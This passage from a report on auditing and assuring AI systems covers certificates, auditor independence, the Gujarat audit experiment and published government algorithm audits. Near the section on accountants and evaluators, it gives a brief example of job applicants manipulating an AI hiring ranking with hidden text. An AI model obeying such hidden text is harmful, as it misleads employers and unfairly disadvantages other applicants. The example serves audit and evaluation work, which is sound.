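3. It meets basic expectations, but there isn't evidence that it meets best practice.
4. It meets best practice.

These grades describe the system, whereas reasonable and limited assurance describe how sure the accountant is, so a careful reader would want both. The first grade is a good idea because a supplier that withholds its data gets a visible result instead of a shorter report. The researchers meant all parts of the rubric to count equally, which is harder to defend because a hiring tool's fit with existing workflows would then matter as much as whether it works for disabled applicants.

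The researchers tried the process on two systems. One labelled business documents at a private firm with over 1,000 employees, which had already abandoned it. They interviewed four people who had worked on it. Managers had pushed the project through largely to show that the firm was doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that it was feasible. Nobody had properly consulted the intended users, and one designer described "building something that no one was asking for".

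The other system helped a public agency allocate housing assistance and was still in testing. One of the seven people interviewed, an end-user, wanted to know how the model would affect people but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on the model, so some knowledge of it had left with earlier staff.

Interviews can reveal problems that a test of the model's accuracy would miss, but they are weaker evidence that the whole process works. The researchers didn't collect the data, performance results or documentation of either system, so they didn't properly test the half of the process that deals with outcomes. They also used the first case to design the rubric, so only the housing system tested it on a new case, and they interviewed none of the people seeking housing. The researchers call their evidence exploratory.

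Six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance then heard a ten-minute presentation. Most found the process comprehensive and thought professionals could learn it easily. Three expected errors from differences in assessors' skills or judgement, or from not knowing in advance what information an assessor would need. One also thought it suited general-purpose AI less well. Several wanted changes for companies that build on someone else's model, as suppliers of hiring tools commonly do.

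The most discouraging comment came from a lawyer at a large car company, who couldn't "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. The lawyer thought internal teams already knew the business and the system better. The researchers accept that companies lack the incentives and suggest doing at least one assessment early, before a company has spent much money on a project it ought to drop.

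### Should a certificate change what a buyer believes?

Sellers and holders of certificates tend to be confident that certificates build trust. Fin, whose product has an AIUC-1 certificate, calls it a "trust signal" for buyers, boards and regulators. KPMG's announcement quotes an AIUC co-founder making a similar claim. One expert in the Carnegie Mellon study thought that wide use of the process could promote trust. These are opinions from interested or sympathetic people, and the study didn't test whether a report changed what any buyer or user believed.

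It is easier to work out how much a certificate *should* change a buyer's mind. Suppose 30 of 100 suppliers of hiring software sell a seriously biased ranking. If all 100 apply for a certificate and the certifier rejects half of the biased ones and nobody else, 15 of the 85 certified suppliers are biased, so the certificate reduces the buyer's risk from 30% to 18%.

If the certifier never examines rankings, it will certify biased and fair suppliers at the same rate, and the risk that a certified supplier is biased stays at 30%. The certificate could still carry some information if careful companies are more likely to apply. If 60% of fair suppliers and 40% of biased ones are certified, then of 100 suppliers, 54 are certified and 12 of those are biased, or 22%. A buyer who treats the certificate as a test of fairness would be mistaken, because the lower risk comes from which suppliers applied.

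A company can test how its purchasing staff react to certificates by giving them two versions of the same supplier file, one of which includes a certificate for a different product. If that certificate raises their rating of the supplier, they are probably responding to the logo rather than to what the certificate covers.

### Reading the supplier's certificate

Now imagine that the supplier of the job-application system sends a one-page ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The company's auditor could go through it like this:

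| On the certificate | What it leaves unanswered |
|---|---|
| Scope: "development of candidate-assessment software" | Does this include the ranking product that the company bought, and its daily operation? |
| Site: Dublin | Who trains the model, if the data team works in another city? |
| Valid from 10 March 2025 to 9 March 2028 | When did the certifier last visit, and which version was running then? |
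| Statement of Applicability, version 1.2 | Which controls did the supplier exclude, and why? |
| No test results | How does the software rank women, disabled people or applicants with career breaks? |
| No mention of customers | What does the supplier assume that the company does for itself? |

The auditor can settle several of these by asking for the Statement of Applicability, the latest surveillance report and any failures the supplier hasn't yet corrected. If the supplier refuses to share even the Statement, its certificate gives the company little assurance.

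A SOC 2 report would be longer but leave similar gaps. If it covers January to June, a customer who reads it in November learns nothing from it about the months since June. Suppliers often cover those months with a letter stating that nothing important has changed, but the accountant gives no opinion on the letter. The supplier may also leave another company's services out of the examination, including the language model that produces the rankings. The report should disclose this, but often does so in a section that few buyers read.

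SOC 2 reports can also list controls that the supplier expects its customers to perform. In this case the list might include "a qualified person reviews each rejection before the customer sends it". An accountant who gives a favourable opinion then assumes that customers do this. But on the day the auditor examined, the company's recruiter opened only 28% of the files.

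## Who checks that auditors are independent and competent?

A favourable report on the hiring software means little if the auditor feared losing the client or didn't understand the model. Readers can rarely tell whether either was the case, because the report's conclusion would look the same.

An outside auditor's main conflict of interest comes from the fee. Suppose the supplier pays a firm €50,000 a year to audit its ranking, and the firm hopes to keep the client for another four years. A damaging finding could cost the firm €200,000 in future fees. The firm knows that the supplier can hire another auditor next year, so the supplier doesn't have to ask for a lenient report.

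The Federation of American Scientists objects in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies chose. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, many of these assessors are small, which makes them more dependent on each client. A €50,000 fee is 1% of revenue for a firm that earns €5 million a year, but 25% for one that earns €200,000.

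Internal auditors don't compete for the audit, but the managers they examine may control their pay, promotion or budget. If the finance director sponsored the hiring system and also decides how many auditors the company employs, a formal reporting line to the board offers limited protection. The board can reduce this conflict by appointing the head of internal audit, setting that person's pay and approving the audit budget. It can also ask to see the draft report before managers comment on it.

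### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from pollution control. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, couldn't audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably inventing readings.

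The researchers took 473 plants and randomly moved about half of them to a new arrangement with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover real measurements.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, a procedure called back-checking.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

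The other plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of those plants, so the researchers could compare reported with actual pollution in both groups:

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the legal limit | About 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
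| Back-check readings of airborne particles in the same range | 19% | 14% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Audit firms that worked in both groups at once reported more truthfully under the new arrangement, so better firms joining the scheme can't explain the result. The reform didn't end false reporting, since auditors still reported far more readings just below the limit than the back-checks found.

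Pollution also fell at the plants under the new arrangement, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest plants accounted for the reduction, and the share of readings within the legal limit did not rise significantly. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator enforced the limit. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was just above the limit. The average reduction also depends partly on a few extreme readings, and it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the top 1%.

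Because the researchers tested the four parts as one package, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this part helped, but that comparison wasn't randomized. The researchers also argue that the parts depend on each other. Without back-checks, an auditor can take a higher fee without reporting more accurately, and if plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable. They put the extra cost at around $1,300 per plant and, very tentatively, the benefits at $7,300.

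### How far does this carry over to AI?

The experiment is better evidence that AI auditing has a conflict of interest than that the same solution would work there. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired the auditor, and they believed that the same conflict exists in all of them. But they warned that their results might not hold in other sectors or last beyond two years, for instance if the back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

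One difference is that AI audits involve judgment as well as measurement. Two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar readings, and two auditors can likewise calculate the same selection rates from the same applications, or trace the same rejections through a log. Back-checks would suit this work well. They suit a conclusion such as "management oversees the system adequately" much less, because two honest auditors may disagree, and paying auditors for accuracy could then penalize the one who was right.

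Gujarat's auditors also knew how to measure pollution but often chose not to. An AI auditor who has never thought to test how a ranking treats career breaks will miss any bias against people who have taken them, however the auditor is paid, and a back-checker with the same training would miss it too.

Enforcement also matters. The dirtiest plants had reason to clean up because the regulator could act on an accurate report, whereas the supplier of a biased ranking has less reason to fix it if the audit goes only to the supplier. Random assignment also needs enough qualified auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms at work in the first year, but few firms may be able to examine a complex AI system. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for audits in which learning about the client takes a lot of work.

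### Shortcuts in SOC 2 work

Accountants have licences, ethics rules and peer review, in which one firm examines another's work. Many buyers of AI rely on SOC 2 reports, in which accountants report on suppliers' controls, but quality problems have still appeared in these reports.

Software companies now sell tools that collect evidence for these reports, which can save accountants a lot of time. But some vendors advertise speed above all. In *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*, published in the AICPA's Journal of Accountancy, the chair of the AICPA's SOC 2 working group warned that speed "may come at the expense of quality and objectivity".

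Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice president, described a worse practice in the Journal of Accountancy article *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*. Some vendors allegedly promise a favourable opinion and draft a standard report, which an accountant signs without doing any of the work. Pawlicki stressed that most SOC 2 reports come from firms that do the job properly, but gave no figure for the rest.

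These arrangements add a second conflict of interest, because an accountant who gets clients through a vendor depends on that vendor as well as on the clients. Pawlicki warned accountants about contracts that limit their power to set the scope and timing of their work, obtain evidence or report deficiencies.

In May 2026 the AICPA issued guidance to peer reviewers. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, looking at one SOC 2 file is often not enough, because a copied report can look sensible on its own. A reviewer who sees warning signs, such as an implausibly short timetable, should compare several files (often about five) from different partners at the firm and look at the previous year's reports.

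If the firm used identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests for clients with different risks, the reviewer will probably call the work "nonconforming", meaning it materially breaches professional standards. The firm may then have to change its quality management or let an outsider review its completed work. The AICPA also planned to contact lead reviewers early, from 1 June. It has specialists recheck some reviewers' conclusions, much like the back-checks in Gujarat.

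Peer review can't catch people who never enrol, including those who sign reports without a licence, although Pawlicki pointed out that signing without one breaks state law. A firm also selects its own reviewer, according to the AICPA's questions and answers on peer review (2026), so a reviewer who wants repeat business has some reason to be lenient. A buyer can at least ask the firm for its latest peer review report and find out whether the reviewer looked at any SOC 2 work.

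### Bank supervisors and internal auditors

In banking, government supervisors provide a check that doesn't depend on which auditor the bank chooses. Xiao (2026) reports in *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry* that risk managers fear the United States is replacing supervisors with auditors, which could compromise the auditors' independence.

A bank could lose a second check on its models if supervisors only read its internal auditors' reports instead of testing the models themselves. Suppose the auditors miss 20% of serious faults, and supervisors who test independently miss half of those. Together they miss 10%, but if the supervisors only read the reports, they miss 20%. Relying on the reports also makes the auditors' position more awkward, because they then work partly for the regulator while the bank pays them, and managers may tell them less.

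Relying on internal auditors can be reasonable, because they know the bank well and work there all year, while supervisors have limited time. Supervisors could keep much of the benefit of a second check by repeating a random sample of the auditors' tests. They would have most reason to do this for generative AI, which the regulators' model risk guidance, SR 26-2, excludes.

### What the remedies cost

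Accreditation already exists for certifiers of AI management systems, and a similar scheme could check other AI auditors' staff, methods and independence. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund AI evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks "Who audits the AI auditors?" about a White House accord on AI. Her firm sells the accredited assurance she discusses, so it would probably gain from a rule requiring it.

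Accreditation's fees and paperwork are hardest on small firms, and detailed rules could lock in testing methods before anyone knows which ones work. Accreditors would also need a way to measure competence. They could give each audit team a test system with planted faults and see how many it finds, much as accreditors of medical laboratories send out samples whose contents they already know. A test with only a few faults would give a rough estimate of a team's competence.

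**Disclosure and cooling-off rules** deal with personal and financial ties. A cooling-off rule makes people wait for a set time after leaving a company before they may audit it, or after auditing a company before they may work for it. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with over 100 signatories, covers evaluators who work inside the developers of the most capable models. It calls on evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and refuse any payment that depends on their findings. It also says the developers should not own or govern the evaluators' organisations, or have other significant business with them.

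In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises AEF-1, the Forum's longer standard. He argues that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors to an evaluator can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He also points out that evaluators may worry about losing future access. Disclosure can't remove this concern, which applies even to evaluators who take no money.

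In a small field, strict cooling-off rules can exclude many of the people qualified to do an audit. If 30 of the 100 people able to test a certain kind of model had worked for its developers in the past two years, a two-year wait would exclude all 30, possibly including those who know the models best. A less restrictive rule would let these people explain how the system works but not decide what goes into the report.

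**Pooled payment** follows the Gujarat model. Companies pay into a fund, and someone else picks the auditor and sets the fee. If the fee is too low, auditors will cut corners again. A flat fee suits AI badly because a simple CV filter takes far less work to audit than an agent with access to email. Back-checks add to the cost, but they don't have to be frequent. If each false reading has a 20% chance of being back-checked, an auditor who invents ten readings has about an 89% chance of having at least one checked. If a back-check costs as much as the original work, checking at this rate adds 20% to the total cost.

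Legal protection matters most for auditors whom the company didn't invite, because it may sue them for breaking its terms of use. According to Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, outside testers of ordinary software had legal protections that testers of general-purpose AI still lacked. One proposal presented there would create a formal process for reporting AI flaws and settling disputes about them. Any protection needs conditions, such as limits on what testers may do with personal data, or people with bad intentions could claim it too.

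Auditors can be protected from retaliation and still be held responsible for careless work. But liability changes what they are willing to examine. *Independent Evaluations*, from the US government agency NTIA, records one commenter's view that if auditors could be liable for false assurance, AI audits should stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions. An auditor can safely answer whether the company ran the annual bias test, but applicants care more about whether the ranking is fair.

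**A public oversight body** could license auditors, inspect their work and punish misconduct. fathomai's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* describes how financial auditing acquired such institutions over decades, usually after failures. In the United States, the Enron and WorldCom scandals led to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which put the auditors of public companies under PCAOB oversight. Companies still hired their own auditors after that. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US securities regulator supported making companies change auditors regularly, but the reform did not pass. An oversight body for AI would also have to hire from the same small group of experts as the audit firms, probably at lower pay.

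Even with all of these remedies, an independent auditor can still answer the wrong question if the law sets too narrow a scope. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US advocacy group, warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools, whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

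### The UK tries to build a profession

The UK has chosen to develop the profession before regulating it. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, which the science and technology ministry (DSIT) published in September 2025, counts over 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market. They added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024, and DSIT thinks this could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption come down. Firms that assess other companies' systems make up only a small part of the market.

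The government considered certifying these firms but decided in its roadmap that the market was too new for general requirements on firms' practices and skills, according to the law firm Wiggin (2025). *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), from the accountants' institute ICAEW, similarly notes that questions remain about what good AI assurance looks like. The government therefore promised a consortium to develop the profession, a framework of skills, a map of the information that assessors need from companies, and a fund for new methods. The fund is worth £11 million, according to the *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) entry in an OECD database.

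BCS, the professional body for computing, chairs the consortium, which began work in June 2026. Its tasks include a voluntary code of ethics, the skills framework and the information map, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. All three were still in progress at the roadmap's first anniversary, according to *One year on* by the trade association techUK.

This order is reasonable, since nobody can sensibly license auditors before deciding what they should know. But it does little yet to help a company avoid a bad auditor, because a voluntary code can't exclude anyone from the market and the firms that most need it can decline to sign. The information map could help sooner, because a buyer could copy it into a supply contract and require the supplier to give auditors the access it describes.

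### Should accountants or technical evaluators lead?

Few people know both auditing and AI. Wiggin notes that British assurance providers struggle to find staff with the right skills, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) calls the field fragmented and largely ad hoc. Most audits therefore need a team that combines both kinds of expertise, and someone has to decide what the team tests and sign the report.

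Accountants have a stronger claim to independence than technical evaluators. They can lose their licences, and they have long experience of sampling records and documenting their work. The SOC 2 problems show that licensing doesn't guarantee good work, but it does let the profession investigate and punish bad work. Technical evaluators are better at finding faults in a model, and an accountant who can't judge their tests may accept a weak test because the paperwork is complete. However, many evaluators work for small organisations that depend on AI companies for money or access.

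The AICPA's joint scheme with AIUC, which Bramwell covered in October, already divides the work between accountants and evaluators. Who should lead probably depends on the claim being audited. An accountant would lead on who could change the model last year, and an evaluator on whether applicants can manipulate the ranking with hidden text.

In either case, whoever leads shouldn't be able to remove the other's findings. Suppose the evaluator finds that hidden text works in three of 200 attempts, and the accountant considers that 1.5% success rate immaterial. The report should give the number and both opinions, because an employer with 40,000 applicants a year may reasonably side with the evaluator.

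## What have published audits of AI systems found?

Much of the public evidence comes from state audit offices, because they don't depend on fees from the bodies they audit and usually publish their reports. Most often, these offices have found that an agency lacked a safeguard or couldn't show that the safeguard worked. They have seldom measured how many people a system treated wrongly.

### Nine Dutch government algorithms

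The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) describes one of the more detailed audits. The court chose from algorithms in current use, looking for ones with a large effect on people or businesses and a high risk of irresponsible use, and for a mix of policy areas and methods. The government had no basic requirements for algorithms, so the auditors had drawn up their own criteria in 2021, after consulting many agencies.

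The criteria cover governance, the model and its data, privacy, and IT management. *Algoritmes getoetst*, the full report by the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), explains how the auditors scored each algorithm. They answered a list of questions about it and rated the risk that remained after the agency's safeguards. An algorithm failed if this residual risk was high on even one important element.

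| Algorithm | Result | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Decides whether drivers are medically fit | Passed | |
| Matches traffic fines to addresses | Passed | |
| Checks benefit payments | Passed | |
| Awards Covid support to businesses | Failed | IT controls |
| Awards housing benefit | Failed | IT controls |
| Assesses state pension applications | Failed | IT controls |
| Forecasts where and when crime will happen (police) | Failed | No bias checks, no privacy assessment, IT controls |
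| Checks whether a foreign national is already registered | Failed | Outsourced without clear responsibilities |
| Judges the quality of passport photos | Failed | Outsourced, no privacy assessment |

None of the six agencies that failed the audit knew whether access was limited to the staff who needed it. This is an old problem in Dutch government IT and has little to do with AI, but someone with access they should not have could change how an algorithm decides on pensions.

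The passport case is closer to the hiring example. The identity office had no clear agreements with the supplier it hired to develop and run the software, and could no longer check whether the software worked properly. It didn't know which characteristics the software used, so nobody could rule out that the software rejected photos of people of some nationalities more often than others.

Most of the agencies didn't check for bias and didn't routinely have the expertise to do so. The auditors couldn't rule out bias in some of the algorithms. This finding concerns the agencies' controls and doesn't establish how the algorithms treated people. The pension algorithm, for example, could have failed on access rights while calculating every pension correctly.

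The three algorithms that passed were all technically simple. Two exchange data between organisations, and one is a decision tree. The auditors reasonably took the passes as proof that responsible use is possible, but the passes are weak evidence that an agency could meet the same criteria with a complicated machine learning model.

### Systems missing from the list

In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations which AI systems they used or had used (*Focus on AI in central government*, published in Dutch as *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*). All 70 replied. They named 433 systems, including 120 in use, 167 experiments and 141 that they had stopped using. About 5% of the 433 were in the public register of algorithms. For more than half of the systems, the organisations hadn't weighed the risks against the benefits.

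These figures come from the organisations' own answers, and the auditors concluded that organisations have an incentive to rate their systems as low risk. An Algemene Rekenkamer presentation quotes one organisation that had provisionally classed simple AI without external effects as "minimal" risk and expected to have to "reclassify some systems" when it did the actual classification. The survey's count of low-risk systems is therefore much less reliable than its evidence that many risk assessments are missing.

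State auditors in New South Wales found a similar problem in 2026 when they examined ten agencies that make more significant use of AI. All ten kept an AI register, but only four recorded the AI they had formally assessed, according to IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run*. Inside State Government's *NSW agencies fall short in grants, consultants, purchasing cards and AI audit* quotes the auditors as finding that agencies also didn't "centrally track costs". This makes it harder to complete the registers, because spending records are one of the better ways to find unlisted systems.

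Lists also go out of date quickly. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) counted 571 AI uses in the inventories of 11 US agencies in 2023 and 1,110 a year later. Uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282. An auditor who planned the 2024 work from the 2023 inventories would have missed at least 49% of the 2024 entries, which were either new or previously unreported.

### Assessments that agencies skipped

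In 2025, Australia's national audit office (ANAO) rated the tax office's arrangements "partly effective" in all three areas it examined: governing AI, designing and deploying models, and monitoring them. ANAO chose the tax office for its first audit of AI governance because the office uses technology extensively.

The tax office had 43 models of its own in production in May 2024. As of August, 74% of its models in production, or roughly 32, had no completed data ethics assessment. The office's own framework required these assessments, so the auditors could hold it to its own rules without having to argue about what makes a model ethical.

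The auditors also looked at the 14 models that the tax office had deployed since July 2023 and found gaps in its ethical, security, privacy and legal assessments. For the models on work-related expenses, staff had considered two possible biases but couldn't show that they had considered whether the data suited the purpose.

The 74% counts models without a completed assessment and doesn't measure how many harm taxpayers. A model without an assessment may be fair, and completing one doesn't make an unfair model acceptable. ANAO acknowledged that it was still building the skills to test how AI tools work in practice, and it started with governance, which it could already audit.

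The Dutch police also skipped an assessment that the law requires. Their iTrechter software analyses data from sensors such as motorway number-plate cameras, and flags vehicles that match a profile of criminal behaviour. Officers decide whether to stop them. Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*, a May 2026 report on the justice ministry, tested iTrechter on 48 risks using the 2021 criteria. The police controlled most of these risks well or partly. For instance, a prosecutor has to approve each profile, and no profile may run for more than a year.

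The Dutch police had done no privacy impact assessment, and the 2022 audit had found none for their crime forecasts either. In June 2026 the auditors told members of parliament that in about half of the profiles they had examined, the police hadn't explicitly justified why they needed the personal data (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2026). The police also had no measures against indirect discrimination, which could occur if a profile doesn't mention nationality but flags behaviour that is common in one group for innocent reasons.

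Sometimes the criteria themselves have gaps. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the US government's guidance to its agencies doesn't fully address the main privacy risks of AI, so an agency could follow all of it and still overlook one of those risks.

### Results that nobody measured

ANAO found no evidence that the tax office was continuously monitoring the performance of any of the 14 newer models. The tax office had monitored the expenses models to some extent but hadn't reported a baseline, so it couldn't show what difference those models had made.

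The Dutch police don't record what iTrechter's hits lead to, so they can't calculate how often the resulting stops uncover something illegal. If they knew, for example, that officers had stopped 200 cars because of hits and found something illegal in ten, they could compare this 5% success rate with the rate for cars that officers pick without the software. If the software did no better, it would be hard to justify collecting the data.

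In the 2024 Dutch survey, organisations didn't know whether 35% of the systems they were using met expectations, in some cases because nobody had set goals. They were more positive about systems they had abandoned, reporting that 58% had worked as expected or better. Some of these were abandoned for reasons other than performance, such as a lack of staff to develop them further, but people may also remember a discontinued project favourably when nobody measured its performance.

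A system can run for years with errors that monitoring might have caught. The Dutch probation service used an algorithm called OxRec to estimate whether suspects and offenders would reoffend. NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026) reports that the service used it about 44,000 times a year to advise judges and prosecutors. The justice inspectorate investigated, and OECD's *Dutch Probation Service Suspends Faulty AI Recidivism Algorithm* (2026) records that errors in the formulas and data had caused the algorithm to underestimate risks and had affected legal decisions since 2018. The service has stopped using it.

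Dutch News (2026) also reports that researchers warned the justice ministry in 2020 about OxRec's use of postcodes. The warning did not cover the faulty formulas, but a thorough review in 2020 might have found both problems. At 44,000 uses a year, the service would have made more than 200,000 further assessments between the warning and the suspension.

An audit of governance alone would probably have missed the error that the inspectorate found in the OxRec formula. An auditor who checked only whether the probation service had a policy, an owner and a privacy assessment for OxRec could have found all three in order.

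### Do agencies act on the findings?

After the 2022 audit, the Dutch state secretary for digitalisation asked departments to have their information and privacy officers judge whether the six algorithms that failed could responsibly stay in use during repairs. She concluded from their answers that the algorithms could. This was a sensible temporary measure, but the review was not independent, because the officers worked within the government whose algorithms had failed.

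Several agencies disputed the findings of the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022). The auditors replied that their criteria came from existing laws and standards. They called the responses of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying".

The police system in that audit, CAS, has the best-documented aftermath. According to the Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, it divided a police team's area into 125-by-125-metre squares and used past police records to estimate where certain crimes were likely to happen soon. The auditors worried that if the police had watched some neighbourhoods more closely in the past, the forecasts would lead them to keep doing so.

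In June 2022, the justice minister defended CAS by arguing that using data that doesn't depend on police actions limits how far the algorithm can reinforce police bias (Tweede Kamer, 2022). This argument holds to some extent for burglaries, which victims report themselves. But the register shows that CAS also counted the known suspects living near each square, and who becomes a known suspect depends partly on where the police look.

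By November the dispute had turned to which law applied. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Mutluer (PvdA) en Van Baarle (DENK)* (2022), members of two parties asked the minister to explain the objection that the auditors should have applied the Police Data Act instead of the EU's general data protection rules, and which conclusions would have been different. They were right to ask the second question, because the choice of law doesn't change whether a bias check was done.

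The police phased out CAS from December 2025, three and a half years after the audit. A new minister said in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid El Abassi (DENK)* (2026) that CAS no longer met current standards, that its practical value was unclear, and that fixing it would have taken more effort than it was worth. He attributed the decision to the police's own quality reviews, which had begun about a year and a half earlier, and didn't mention the audit. The audit may well have encouraged those reviews, but the public record doesn't show that it did.

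Australia's tax office was more receptive and accepted all seven of ANAO's recommendations in full (ATO 2025). It planned to have an AI policy by December 2025 and to monitor all its models by December 2026. It was already working on both during the audit, so they can't be attributed entirely to the audit.

Agreement can also be cheap when the recommendation is modest. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* asked four US departments and agencies to require their officials to collect lessons from buying AI, and all four agreed. GAO had reviewed 13 of their purchases in depth. An earlier GAO audit examined agencies' AI inventories and their compliance with federal AI requirements. It made recommendations to 19 agencies, including the Office of Management and Budget, which issues the government's AI guidance, and their responses were more mixed:

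| Response to the recommendations | Agencies |
|---|---|
| Agreed | 10 |
| Partly agreed | 3 |
| Neither agreed nor disagreed | 4 |
| Disagreed | 1 |
| Agreed with one, disagreed with another | 1 |

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) identified 94 federal requirements on AI, so a lack of rules doesn't explain the agencies' shortcomings. A lack of staff is a better explanation in at least one case. Another GAO report titled *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, examined how the Defense Department carries out its policy of "responsible AI", which is meant to keep its systems safe, lawful and ethical. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February. At that time, the office that oversees the policy had filled three of its ten authorised posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*), although other staff also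 share the work.

GAO recommended that the office address its staffing needs and define who does what in the forum where officials discuss problems with responsible AI. It also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on AI, presumably because the department had not yet done so.

The government offices in these cases can't force an auditee to change, so they rely on publicity, parliament and following up later. OxRec's suspension suggests that a demonstrated error may get a quicker response than a missing safeguard, since a wrong formula is harder to dispute than the need for another assessment. But one case can't prove this, and unlike the Gujarat experiment, none of these audits had a comparison group to show what agencies would have done without an audit.

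### Audits of private companies

Companies rarely publish audits of their AI unless a law requires it. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year and to post a summary of the results. The auditor compares how often the tool favours applicants of different sexes and ethnic groups. The law doesn't require the same comparison for disabled applicants or people with career breaks, so the company in the hiring example could comply without finding out whether its tool disadvantages either group.

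Researchers who searched the websites of several hundred employers found audit summaries on only a small fraction of them. The rest may not have broken the law, because the law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. The hiring company could argue that its recruiter makes the decisions. An outsider who finds no audit on its website can't tell whether the company has no such tool, has decided that the law doesn't apply, or is ignoring it.

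The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and found it ineffective. The city relied mainly on complaints and had received hardly any, probably because rejected applicants seldom know that software ranked them. The Comptroller's auditors rechecked companies the city had already reviewed and found many more possible violations than it had, so the low number of known violations was poor evidence that employers were complying.

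The EU's Digital Services Act also requires large platforms to publish their yearly audit reports, though they may remove confidential information. The auditors reach a conclusion on each of a platform's obligations, including its duty to assess the risks it creates for society. A favourable conclusion on that duty means that the platform assessed its risks acceptably, not that the risks are small.

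Jakob Mökander and Luciano Floridi of Oxford University followed the drug company AstraZeneca as it prepared for and went through a voluntary ethics-based audit, which compares an organisation's conduct with ethical principles. Many of the difficulties they saw are common in large organisations. AstraZeneca had to agree on common standards across fairly independent parts of the business, decide which systems the audit should cover, and get staff to change how they worked. It was also hard to measure whether the audit improved outcomes. Their study explains well how such an audit works from the inside, but it covers only one company, which was willing to be studied.

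Organizations publish nothing about most internal audits. Loupe reports that 77% of internal audit functions include AI assessments in their plans, but this figure doesn't show how many of them test a system's output or what those tests find.

### What the selection of audits hides

The auditors looked for risky algorithms, so the failure rate across all Dutch government algorithms may differ from the six in nine they found. Even if they had picked the nine at random, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere between 30% and 93%.

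The sample also left out systems that agencies had already shut down. According to Algemene Rekenkamer, the auditors had initially selected a model that the benefits department used from 2013 to choose applications for manual checks. The department stopped using it in July 2020, so it no longer qualified when the audit began. The data protection authority found that the model's use of nationality was discriminatory. An audit limited to systems in use will tend to miss those that were shut down because they caused problems.

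Switching a system off also has drawbacks, which audits of working systems can miss. Without the benefits model, the department needed more people to check applications. The Social Insurance Bank had promising results when it tested a tool for detecting misuse of personal care budgets, but using it nationally required a change in the law. This left care funders with more manual work and fewer warnings of fraud.

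Audit offices can examine only a few systems a year. The Dutch audit office examines three algorithms a year in its regular audits, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). At that rate, it would need 40 years to cover the 120 AI systems in use in 2024, not counting simpler algorithms or new systems. The 2022 audit covered nine algorithms but not OxRec, although courts had been receiving OxRec's scores for about four years by then.

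## How are developers of the most capable models audited?

The main proposals for auditing frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, cover the whole company. An auditor can learn most of what matters about a pension algorithm by examining the algorithm, its controls and the staff who use it, but this approach would miss much of the risk at a frontier developer. Such a company may use stronger models internally than the ones it sells, and a thief could copy a model before any customer has used it.

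### Why the whole company?

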